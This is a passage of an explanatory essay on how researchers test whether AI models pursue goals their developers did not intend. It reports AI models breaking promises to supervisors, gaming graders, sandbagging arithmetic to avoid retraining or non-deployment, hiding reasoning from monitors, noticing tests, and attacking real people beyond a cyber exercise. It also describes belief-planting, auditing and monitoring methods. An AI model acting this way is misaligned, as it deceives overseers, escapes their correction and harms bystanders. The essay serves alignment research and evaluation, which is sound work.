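The two effects needn't be the same size. With the figures above, someone who starts at even odds should expect a 20.5 per cent chance of misbehaviour in a single edge case. If it happens, their probability of divergence rises from 50 per cent to about 98, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 38. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average 50 per cent. Someone who expects a fair test to make them more confident on average should already be more confident.

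Blackmail in experiments supports the hypothesis that models have divergent goals and are careless about hiding them. It is no evidence that models hide such goals perfectly, because a model that did so would not blackmail anyone in an experiment. Proponents who cite the blackmail may answer that a well-behaved model could be hiding divergent goals, but the blackmail doesn't support that answer if the hiding is perfect.

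A proponent can hold both hypotheses at once. Suppose they assign a probability of 50 per cent to a caring model, 25 to a careless diverging model and 25 to a hidden diverging one, and suppose the hidden model misbehaves as rarely as the caring one. Ten clean cases would nearly rule out the careless model and lower the total probability of divergence from 50 per cent to about 33, almost all of it from the hidden model. The clean results therefore count against divergence, but more of the same kind would hardly change the probability after that, and only a test that a hidden model would fail could lower it much further.

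Critics have to follow the same rule. Barnett and colleagues cite how rarely people catch AIs plotting, so they would have to count it against their view if people began to catch AIs plotting often. If they dismissed those plots as human rather than alien, they would also have to stop citing the absence of plots. Similarly, if a critic thinks a caring model is as likely as a diverging one to encourage a delusion late in a long conversation, then a model that doesn't encourage one gives no evidence that it cares.

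## Experiments that set the grader's wishes against the developer's

To tell a reward-seeking model from one that wants what its developers want, researchers need a situation where the two motives lead to different actions. In a simple example described by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of o3, an OpenAI model, for a random odd number. A stray-looking block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

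One answer proves little, especially since the researchers chose it for being striking. The model may also have read the block as another instruction. But a good test needs a conflict like this one, in which the model can identify what the user wants and what the grader rewards but can't satisfy both.

### Asking the model what it would do

The easiest test to run is to describe a conflict and ask the model how it would act. Many safety tests work this way. In one question from a test called TrustLLM, the model plays a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers poorly predict what the same model will do as an agent, when it can use tools and act on its own.

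Their example is a model that its company is about to replace. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a few paragraphs saying that a version with more safety training will take over tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself first, and is then asked whether it will. An agent would instead receive a jumble of messages, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival lab's agent and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. It would have to work out for itself that the email was about its own replacement, notice that it could copy itself without being given two options to choose from, and then carry out the copying step by step.

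Psychologists have the same problem with people. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it are more outgoing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want similar evidence for models, and they add that anyone who uses a questionnaire assumes the model can predict its own behavior and will report it accurately. They concede that their case is preliminary and that it is still an open empirical question whether a model's answers match its behavior. The two might correlate fairly well.

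The objection doesn't apply to tests of how well a model predicts human moral judgements. So a questionnaire can be a fair test of whether a model understands intent, even if it is weak evidence about whether the model cares. For example, ChatGPT gave the right answer about encouraging delusions but still encouraged them.

### Telling the model in the prompt

A better test gives an agent an actual task and mentions in the prompt what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, explains why its experiments didn't rely on this. They required claims that were false and often silly, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop in code. A capable model may not believe such a claim if it only reads it in the prompt.

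A model may also recognise the experiment as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward this. In another, GPT-5.5 took the conflict between users and grader to be a test and wrote its code the way the users liked. A model that cares about users would side with them too, so this outcome doesn't show whether a model cares about users or is seeking the grader's reward.

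Reading a model's reasoning only partly shows whether it is acting to satisfy the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two *checkpoints* of o3 (copies saved partway through training) reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. A model can evidently act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, so Højmark and colleagues looked for a way to change those beliefs and observe the effect on its behaviour.

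### Planting the belief

The researchers used *synthetic document finetuning*. In this technique, they write many fake documents that treat a claim as true, then train the model on them in the same way that it first learned from ordinary text. The model absorbs the claim as background knowledge, so the test prompt doesn't need to mention it.

The experiments began with three choices of Python style, none of which has a right answer. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a list comprehension, which is a single compact expression. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. A program can handle errors gracefully or stop at the first one. Since these choices have nothing to do with ethics, a model has little reason of its own to favour either option.

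Four authorities could have a preference about each choice: the grader, the users of coding models, OpenAI's leadership (standing for the developer) and European Union law. The researchers included EU law as a control because they expected it to matter least to the model. Four authorities, three choices and two possible preferences per choice made 24 fictional worlds. A language model turned the description of each world into about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One was a script for an instructional video, in which solutions with list comprehensions pass 96 per cent of the grader's quality checks. Another was a transcript of a company meeting where a speaker quotes the chief executive on the importance of double quotation marks.

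The documents describe only what the authorities want. They don't show AI models responding to those wishes, because the model under test could then imitate those models.

Planting one belief was not enough to identify a model's motive. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be seeking the reward, or it may have concluded that users probably like comprehensions too. The researchers ran into this problem with a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After the model learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and switched to comprehensions.

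So they planted two opposing beliefs at once. One copy of a model learned that the grader wants comprehensions and the developer wants loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The researchers kept the two sets of documents similar in length, number and tone. They then gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a feature *f*, such as comprehensions:

gap = R(grader wants *f*, developer wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants *f*)

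R is the share of valid outputs that have the feature. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's wishes, and a negative gap means it follows the developer's.

A difference in percentages can understate a strong effect when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent. Going from 97 to 99 per cent is a rise of 2 points, but it triples the odds, from about 32 to 1 to 99 to 1. For their main comparisons on coding style, the researchers therefore converted each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R ÷ (1 − R)), before subtracting. They calculated each rate as if there had been one more output with the feature and one more without it, which keeps the logarithm finite when all or none of the outputs have the feature.

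### The promise to the supervisor

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late in the run, whichever authority the researchers set against the grader. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users against leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

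Quotation marks are a low-stakes subject, so the researchers repeated the procedure with honesty. In this test, the model has a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted tool, and it must explicitly promise a supervisor not to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other had learned the reverse. Each copy took the test about 300 times.

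| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership prefers honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership prefers finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the checkpoints is even larger when measured as odds. Reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one.

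In the 9 per cent condition, the model had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so it also went against its developers' stated preference when it kept its promise. Keeping the promise was honest, but it was also what the grader happened to reward, so the 9 per cent is not the good result it may appear to be.

A model that followed its developers would have produced the opposite pattern, breaking few promises in the first condition and many in the second, for a negative gap. A model firmly committed to honesty would have kept its promise in both, for a gap near zero. A model that broke its promises every time out of habit would also have had a gap near zero, so such a gap can't show by itself that a model is well behaved. A large positive gap is expected from a reward-seeking model and would be surprising from any of these three.

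The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing made it no worse. Most of the gap came from the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest overall, whichever behaviour the grader was said to reward. That possibility is a reason to compare the two conditions with each other and to be careful with either number alone.

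In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator. The late checkpoint's behavior again depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

### Would the method notice anything else?

A method that identified the grader as the favored authority for every model would be worthless. To check for this, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to flatter a different authority, so that they knew the right answer beforehand. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the correct authority every time. The version trained to flatter the grader sided with it over users by 81 points. Results were weaker for the version trained to flatter users. The researchers think it learned the behavior less well because the original model already leaned towards the grader and ranked developers above users. That explanation is plausible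 but worth checking with a better-trained version.

Another check used models trained outside the team by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 in the cheating one. The fake documents never mentioned the tricks this model had learned, so it seems to have also picked up a broader tendency to please graders. Redwood had also trained a version of Kimi K2.5 whose cheating was weaker, and there the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

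*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in an ordinary open model, Olmo 3, and did not find it. Olmo 3's makers had published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. vigji called the result bad for the research and good for Olmo's alignment. The result also supports the claim that reward-seeking is testable, because the experiment can evidently give either result. It doesn't explain why the two models differ, since different organisations trained them in different ways.

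### How much the o3 result supports

Unlike the coin agent, the late o3 checkpoint can illustrate knowing without caring, because it had made an explicit promise, had learned from thousands of documents what its developers preferred, and sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning before siding with the grader. So at least one kind of divergence can be measured in a capable language model. Critics' objection that the proponents' claim has no consequences for present systems therefore doesn't apply to this version of the claim.

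They could fairly answer that the proponents had little to do with it. The experiment tests for a specific motive that the researchers named in advance, and the general warning that AIs will end up with strange drives doesn't specify one. Wanting a high score from the grader also isn't a very alien motive.

A more awkward objection is that OpenAI builds the grader, so a model might treat it as better evidence of what OpenAI wants than anything the leadership says. Similarly, an employee whose company says it values careful work but pays bonuses for speed might conclude that it really wants speed, and could be rushing in order to serve the company. I think this is quite a good objection for quotation marks, because a sensible programmer follows whatever style the automatic checker enforces. It is less convincing for the broken promise, and it fails for the odd number, since the user had said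 exactly what they wanted.

Planting beliefs may also affect models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recite a planted fact but didn't always recall it during a task, and recall stayed low in some environments even after the researchers adjusted the method. Some models produced garbled text after the extra training, and the researchers discarded those outputs. They also can't rule out that something in the documents led models to favour one authority for reasons unrelated to the models' motives. The checks with known models make this less worrying, though they tested coding style, not honesty. Future models may also be better at noticing that a planted fact conflicts with the rest of what they know.

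These checkpoints also lacked safety training and were never used as a product, so it would be wrong to say that the o3 available to the public broke its promises 87 per cent of the time. Safety training might have taught the model to put its developers first, or only that graders reward putting developers first. In the second case, the model would look just as good while it believed that a grader was watching. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's safety training carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Released models also show such behaviour. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, already had its 33-point gap. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests.

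Reward-seeking would also be harder to train away than the coin agent's habit, which a few training levels with the coin elsewhere largely removed. Developers can't add similar tasks against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model that accurately predicts what its grader rewards gets full marks on every task, so its scores give the training procedure nothing to correct.

### Other ways of not caring

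The researchers count a model as reward-seeking if it has some representation of its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, whatever the reason. A model might want approval for its own sake, or so that nobody modifies it before it can pursue something else. As long as a grader is present, both kinds of model will do what they think the grader rewards, and the gap will be the same. They could behave very differently once the grader has no more power over them. The result also doesn't refute Turner's doubt that training will make reward a model's main aim, because a model can respond strongly to its grader without valuing reward most.

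Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a larger family of motives that would all do very well under training, and argues that there is no particular reason to think it the most likely of them. According to the essay, real AIs probably won't have any of these motives in a pure form, and it is far from certain that the motives will arise at all, partly because developers have techniques that help the intended motives score almost as well. Since a model could have a different unintended motive, a small grader gap can rule out only reward-seeking. For example, a chatbot that flatters people out of habit could have no grader gap.

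The result is also specific to coding, which Højmark and colleagues tested because companies train models heavily on it and because code usually comes with visible tests. They think a model could reason about graders when it writes programs but hardly at all when it chats, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given set of tasks.

### A forecast about which motives spread

A theory of training would be more impressive if it could predict which motives will spread, and under what conditions, than if it only explained afterwards why more reinforcement learning made o3 more attentive to its grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during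 reinforcement learning, which people have mostly argued about in words. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

The basic idea resembles natural selection, and biologists have a short formula for that, the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies it to language models. When each possible answer has a fixed trait score, the equation is

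T(next step) − T(now) = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait in the model's answers, and s is how strongly a particular answer shows it. ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers that gain probability tend to have the trait.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers pander to the grader, and one step of training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of all the others by 0.95. The covariance between pandering and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so pandering rises from 20 to 24 per cent of answers. It would rise by the same amount if those answers had scored well for some other reason.

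*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this with a small simulated model. Several runs used the same answers with the same chances of reward, and differed only in which answers had which traits. The reward rose along exactly the same curve each time, but the trait changed differently. A developer who watches only the score therefore can't tell which traits are spreading as it rises.

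Experiments can't refute the equation, which is true by arithmetic. They can refute a claim about which traits will tend to accompany reward, and the forecast about variety is a claim of that kind. The reasoning behind it is that a habit that works in one environment earns reward only there, whereas thinking about the grader can pay off everywhere. Imagine that a model starts out a million times more likely to use a local habit than to think about its grader, and that each rewarded lesson doubles the strength of every approach that would have worked. After 24 lessons in one environment, both have doubled 24 times and the habit keeps its lead. If the same 24 lessons cover 12 environments, each local habit doubles only twice. Thinking about the grader still doubles 24 times, so it gains a factor of 2^22, or about 4 million, and overtakes them all. (Real training is less tidy, because a strategy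 that a model hardly ever tries seldom gets the chance to earn anything.)

A toy model called *Physics of RL* makes the same forecast more precisely. On a plot of the initial chance of reward-seeking against the variety of training, with both scales logarithmic, a nearly straight line separates training that produces reward-seeking from training that doesn't. If reward-seeking starts out ten times less likely, multiplying the variety of training by roughly the same factor offsets this, whether the starting chance was one in a thousand or one in a million.

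One reader of that work pointed out that many innocent things, such as arithmetic, also carry over between environments. Trying to do what the developers want carries over too. If every grader were accurate, a model with that motive would earn as much as a reward-seeker in all environments, so variety alone would favor neither. The forecast therefore mainly concerns whether reward-seeking beats narrow habits. Whether reward-seeking also beats caring about intent depends on how often graders make mistakes and which of the two motives a model learns more easily.

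The o3 result can't count as a success for the December framework, because it had already come out in July and because the checkpoints differed in how much training they had received, not in how varied it was. Olmo 3 doesn't refute the framework either, since vigji compared one model before and after a single course of training. To test the framework properly, researchers would train two copies of the same model with equal amounts of computing, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and then plant the opposing beliefs in both. If the copy with the more varied training had no larger grader gap, and the result held for other models, the forecast would be wrong.

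## Testing models that suspect a test, and looking inside them

A diverging model might behave well only because it suspects a test, so good behaviour in an edge case is weaker evidence of caring. Researchers call this suspicion *evaluation awareness*, and it is now common.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Anthropic admits in its *Risk Report* (2026) that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

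A model can suspect a test without having bad motives, just as an honest student can recognise an exam. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Olmo, the open model family in which vigji looked for reward-seeking, shows some evaluation awareness even before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. This awareness grows when developers train the model on example answers, then stays about the same. So a caring model and a diverging one could both suspect a test, and the only problem is that the diverging one might act on the suspicion.

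### What suspicion can cost

In the earlier illustration, a caring model misbehaved in 1 per cent of edge cases and a diverging model in 40 per cent, and ten clean cases favoured caring by about 150 to 1. Suppose now that the diverging model misbehaves in 40 per cent of edge cases only when it suspects nothing, never misbehaves otherwise, and suspects a test 96 per cent of the time. (Only the 96 comes from a real model.) Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then

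0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016, or 1.6 per cent

and ten clean cases give

(0.99 ÷ 0.984)^10 ≈ 1.06

Together, the clean cases now favour caring by only about 1.06 to 1. It would take more than 800 of them to get back to 150 to 1. Misbehaviour also becomes much weaker evidence, with one instance favouring divergence by only 1.6 to 1, down from 40 to 1.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting any differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) measured how much telling two public Anthropic models about a test changed their behaviour in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs for Fable 5.2, but only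 from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Suppose suspicion reduced the diverging model's misbehaviour by the same proportion as the added line reduced each model's cheating, and everything else in the table, including the 96 per cent, stayed the same.

| Effect of suspicion on the diverging model | Misbehaviour when it suspects a test | Ten clean cases favour caring by |
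|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 150 to 1 |
| As in Fable 5.1 | 37% | 96 to 1 |
| As in Fable 5.2 | 8% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Stops all misbehaviour | 0% | 1.06 to 1 |

The model suspects a test equally often in every row, so the 96 per cent figure can't tell us by itself how much a clean result is worth. We also need to know how much suspicion changes what the model does. (For Fable 5.2 the true effect could be larger than the table assumes, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.)

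If researchers could tell which cases a model had taken for real, they could count only those. Ten such clean cases would again favour caring by 150 to 1. But if the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of cases, researchers would have to run about 250 to get ten that it took for real.

### When "it knew" is an excuse

A proponent who explains away a clean result by saying "it knew it was being tested" is making an *auxiliary assumption*, an added claim that links a theory to an observation. The explanation is fair if someone can check for the suspicion separately, but it is an excuse if the good behaviour is the only evidence that the model was suspicious. Checking means measuring whether the model suspected a test in the cases at issue and whether suspicion makes it behave better, and either result could count against the proponent.

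The second measurement has already contradicted the assumption in one study. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use, where they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in the evaluations, though they should have behaved better there if they had been putting on good behaviour for the testers. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference.

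What the models thought the test was for did matter. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, and telling a model the right or the wrong objective shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might well continue despite a warning.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because a reward-seeking model would also become more careful on learning that the test measures care. A helpful model might do the same, because it has just learned what the testers want. Telling them apart would take a conflict like the one Højmark and colleagues planted.

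Other studies suggest that evaluation awareness should not be treated as one quantity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and finds that a model's ability to detect a test and its tendency to change its behaviour can vary independently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models that suspect a test of their abilities from models that suspect a test of their safety. Both suspicions correlate with more refusals but may not cause them, because the prompts that look most like tests may also be the ones that most deserve a refusal.

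Developers can look for signs that a model suspects a test in its internal activity as well as in its words. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading that activity go through transcripts of the model's behavioural audits, and a judge scored each one. The judge found that in 43 per cent of them the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without that estimate readers don't know which row of the table applies.

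The internal readings are also imprecise. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a simple classifier could detect evaluation awareness from the internal activity of six open models, with a best score above 0.7 in each. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier with this level of accuracy can show that suspicion is common across a large set of transcripts, but its reading is much weaker evidence that the model suspected a test in one particular case.

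### "It thought the people weren't real"

Critics can likewise dismiss bad behaviour by saying that the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real. An incident at AISI in July 2026 tested this claim. AISI asked Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task.

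In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, but its reasons were invalid. The researchers also asked it directly whether an attack would harm real people, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered yes. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

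This comes close to what proponents predict, because the model could state the harm and went ahead anyway. One weakness is that a direct question draws the model's attention to something it may not have considered during the task. Similarly, chatbots could describe good advice for a deluded user and still not give it. But a separate test showed that "it thought they were simulated" is not enough to excuse the behaviour.

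Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. If training improved the models' motives, they should behave about as well when they think a situation is real as when they suspect a test, but if they have only become more suspicious, they should behave worse when they think it is real.

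### Reasoning that the model knows people read

The reasoning that current models write out before they act may not reveal their motives. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a model's stated justification can be invalid, and Højmark and colleagues found o3 acting on beliefs about its grader that it hadn't mentioned.

Models may also detect that their reasoning is being read. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. The best models also need less written reasoning than they used to. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model.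 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than anticipated.

So if a motive doesn't appear in the written reasoning, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A motive that does appear can also be hard to interpret. Before its safety training, o3 produced long passages about what "they" wanted it to think they wanted. When one prompt said that people would review its reasoning if it exploited a hint, it concluded this was a bluff. A researcher who had studied these passages thought they could be read in almost any way, and that nobody could tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

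Another researcher thought the behaviour itself was informative, because a model with a long-term plan would be foolish to reveal its misalignment by exploiting such an obvious trap. The first researcher replied that developers rarely do expensive retraining over a misstep in a toy environment, so a scheming model could reasonably take the risk. Both arguments depend on what the model believes about its developers, which the traces don't establish.

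It is better to treat a motive that appears in a trace as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by changing something that would matter to a model with that motive and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Why o3 did badly at arithmetic

Two groups of researchers did this when they disagreed about o3. In the test, the model had to answer arithmetic questions. It could read in a document that if it scored above 50 per cent, its developers would not deploy it and would train it to forget what it knew about arithmetic. o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose.

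o3 may have wanted to be deployed or to keep its abilities. A more innocent explanation is that it misunderstood what the user wanted. According to the start of the prompt, the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so o3 might have concluded that the user hoped for a low score.

The group that favoured confusion as the explanation developed two changes on DeepSeek's R1, then tried them on o3 without adjustment. One change removed the mention of deployment from the prompt, lengthened the document and labelled the passage about consequences as being for developers only. The other moved the passage into a log of past edits, with a note that models weren't meant to see it but that the policy still applied. In both versions, o3 could still read about the consequences. A model that wanted to avoid them should have kept underperforming, but o3 stopped. The group concluded that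 confusion fully explained its behaviour.

The other group, which had studied o3's underperformance in far more detail, disagreed. They had varied the consequences of a high score, and o3 showed no significant underperformance when the only consequence was an updated spreadsheet, lost points, or an increase or decrease in EU regulation. If o3 had misread the document as a request to do badly, it should have misread these versions too.

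The first group had a good answer to this. Only the consequences about deployment conflicted with the opening line about deployment, so only those would have caused confusion. The group asked for an experiment that removed that line but still varied the consequences, and said the same pattern there would be strong evidence of a wish to be deployed.

The second group already had the data, with 200 runs for each combination. With a minimal prompt that left out deployment, the original consequences still lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The harmless consequences did not significantly lower it with any of the seven prompts. The first group accepted that this met their objection and said they regretted writing that confusion was the full explanation. They still thought confusion explained R1's behaviour.

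In another set of runs, the second group tested the two threats separately. The drop was 5.1 points when o3 stood to lose only its deployment and 14.4 points when it stood to lose only its knowledge of arithmetic. Both results are statistically weaker than the 10.6-point drop, but they suggest that "it wanted to be deployed" may not quite describe the motive.

The second group claimed only that avoiding the consequences was part of o3's motive. They also warned that someone can nearly always find a change that makes misbehaviour disappear, and then say the model was confused. They are right, which is a good reason to demand that each change target only one explanation. The first group tried to do this, but admitted that labelling a passage as only for developers could also work as an instruction to ignore it.

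The result doesn't quite establish that o3 was acting against its developers' intent, because o3 could have believed that they would rather have a model they could deploy. But the confusion explanation was testable, as a good auxiliary assumption should be. It implied that the underperformance would go away once the confusing line was removed, but o3 still underperformed without it.

### A hidden goal with a known answer

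Varying the conditions works when researchers already have a short list of motives to compare. In an *alignment audit*, auditors have to find out what is wrong with a model without such a list, and if they find nothing, they can't easily tell whether there was anything to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by training a model to have an objective and conceal it, then having four human teams investigate.

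The hidden objective was to exploit the flaws of a *reward model*, the model that grades answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. Next they rewarded answers that exploited all but five of these biases. Finally they trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

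The model also exploited the five biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is why the researchers say it had acquired an objective and not just a set of habits. A habit of adding film recommendations would not explain why it exploited a bias it had only read about. The coin agent never faced such a test, because nobody could tell it in words about a new way to earn points.

Asking the model about its goal worked well until the last stage of training. After that, the model almost never disclosed the goal, even when the questioner already knew it. Two less direct methods were to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, or continue a passage about an assistant that was behaving strangely. In the original exercise, these revealed something about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples. In the replication, they also stopped working almost entirely.

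Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. One feature became active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or told users to vote, and also when it read the invented documents about biases. This suggests that one mechanism lay behind behaviours that look unrelated, which is roughly what we would expect of an inner cause.

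But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have passed over it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they aren't sure it would have helped an auditor, and they didn't run their own contest to find out.

Anthropic ran further contests on the original model, with AI agents as the auditors. Unlike people, who can't play again once they know the answer, an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The tools that mattered most were those for reading the model's internal activity and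 searching its training data.

These rates are what make a planted goal useful, because they show how much a clean audit is worth. If auditors find a hidden goal 42 per cent of the time when there is one, and never report one when there isn't, a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.58 and reduces the odds of a hidden goal by 42 per cent. At 13 per cent, it reduces them by only 13 per cent. Without a known answer, nobody could calculate either figure. (The 42 per cent may be flattering, because the researchers developed their agents on the same model that they tested them on.)

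### Dispositions that nobody planted

The success rate for one planted goal may be a poor guide to the rate for others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent that could only talk to the models identified the right behaviour about 37 per cent of the time, with up to ten guesses per model. The best tools raised this to just over 50 per cent. They used a second model to write varied prompts and did not look inside the network.

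Reading a model's internal activity gave mixed results. In one group of models, it raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent, but overall it helped mainly with easier targets. Some tools also produced false signs of misalignment, and the agents often failed to recognise good evidence when they had it.

The behaviours that showed up in nearly every reply were easy to find, but others appeared only in particular situations. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only enthusiastic feedback and treated everyone else normally, so an auditor who never mentioned Anthropic would see nothing odd.

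Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to generalise. Some models were trained on documents that described the behaviour, and others on example conversations that displayed it. The models trained on documents were much easier to audit. Before any training in concealment, they also confessed on about 51 per cent of prompts, compared with about 9 per cent for those trained on conversations. A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can evidently report it more easily than one trained only on examples.

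An implicit disposition that arises by accident in ordinary training is probably more like the second kind, or even harder to detect. No document describes it, so there is no obvious passage to search for in the training data. It may have developed gradually over millions of graded answers, and it may be a collection of habits with no single feature for an auditor to find. The researchers who built the auditing agents say that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative of the ones in real models.

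On the other hand, some accidental dispositions could be easier to find than planted ones, because the model may not have been trained to hide them. The audited model and the 56 models in *AuditBench* had all been trained to hide theirs. Without that training, the replicated model readily explained that reward models' biases had shaped its answers. The chatbots that encouraged delusions didn't hide what they were doing, and journalists found it in ordinary transcripts.

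Auditors could narrow the gap by working on models whose dispositions came from a realistic training fault, such as a faulty grader, rather than from documents written to produce them. Someone would still need to know about the fault to check the auditors' answers. When nobody has noticed a disposition, there is no known answer to check against, so the success rate on planted goals is only a guess at how often an audit would find it.

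## What each side would accept as evidence, and whether today's models can supply it

Suppose auditors correctly conclude that a present-day model has no hidden goal. Proponents and critics would still disagree about how much we can infer from this about much stronger systems. Many proponents think we can infer very little, whereas critics tend to think present models are the best evidence anyone has.

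### "Until it explodes"

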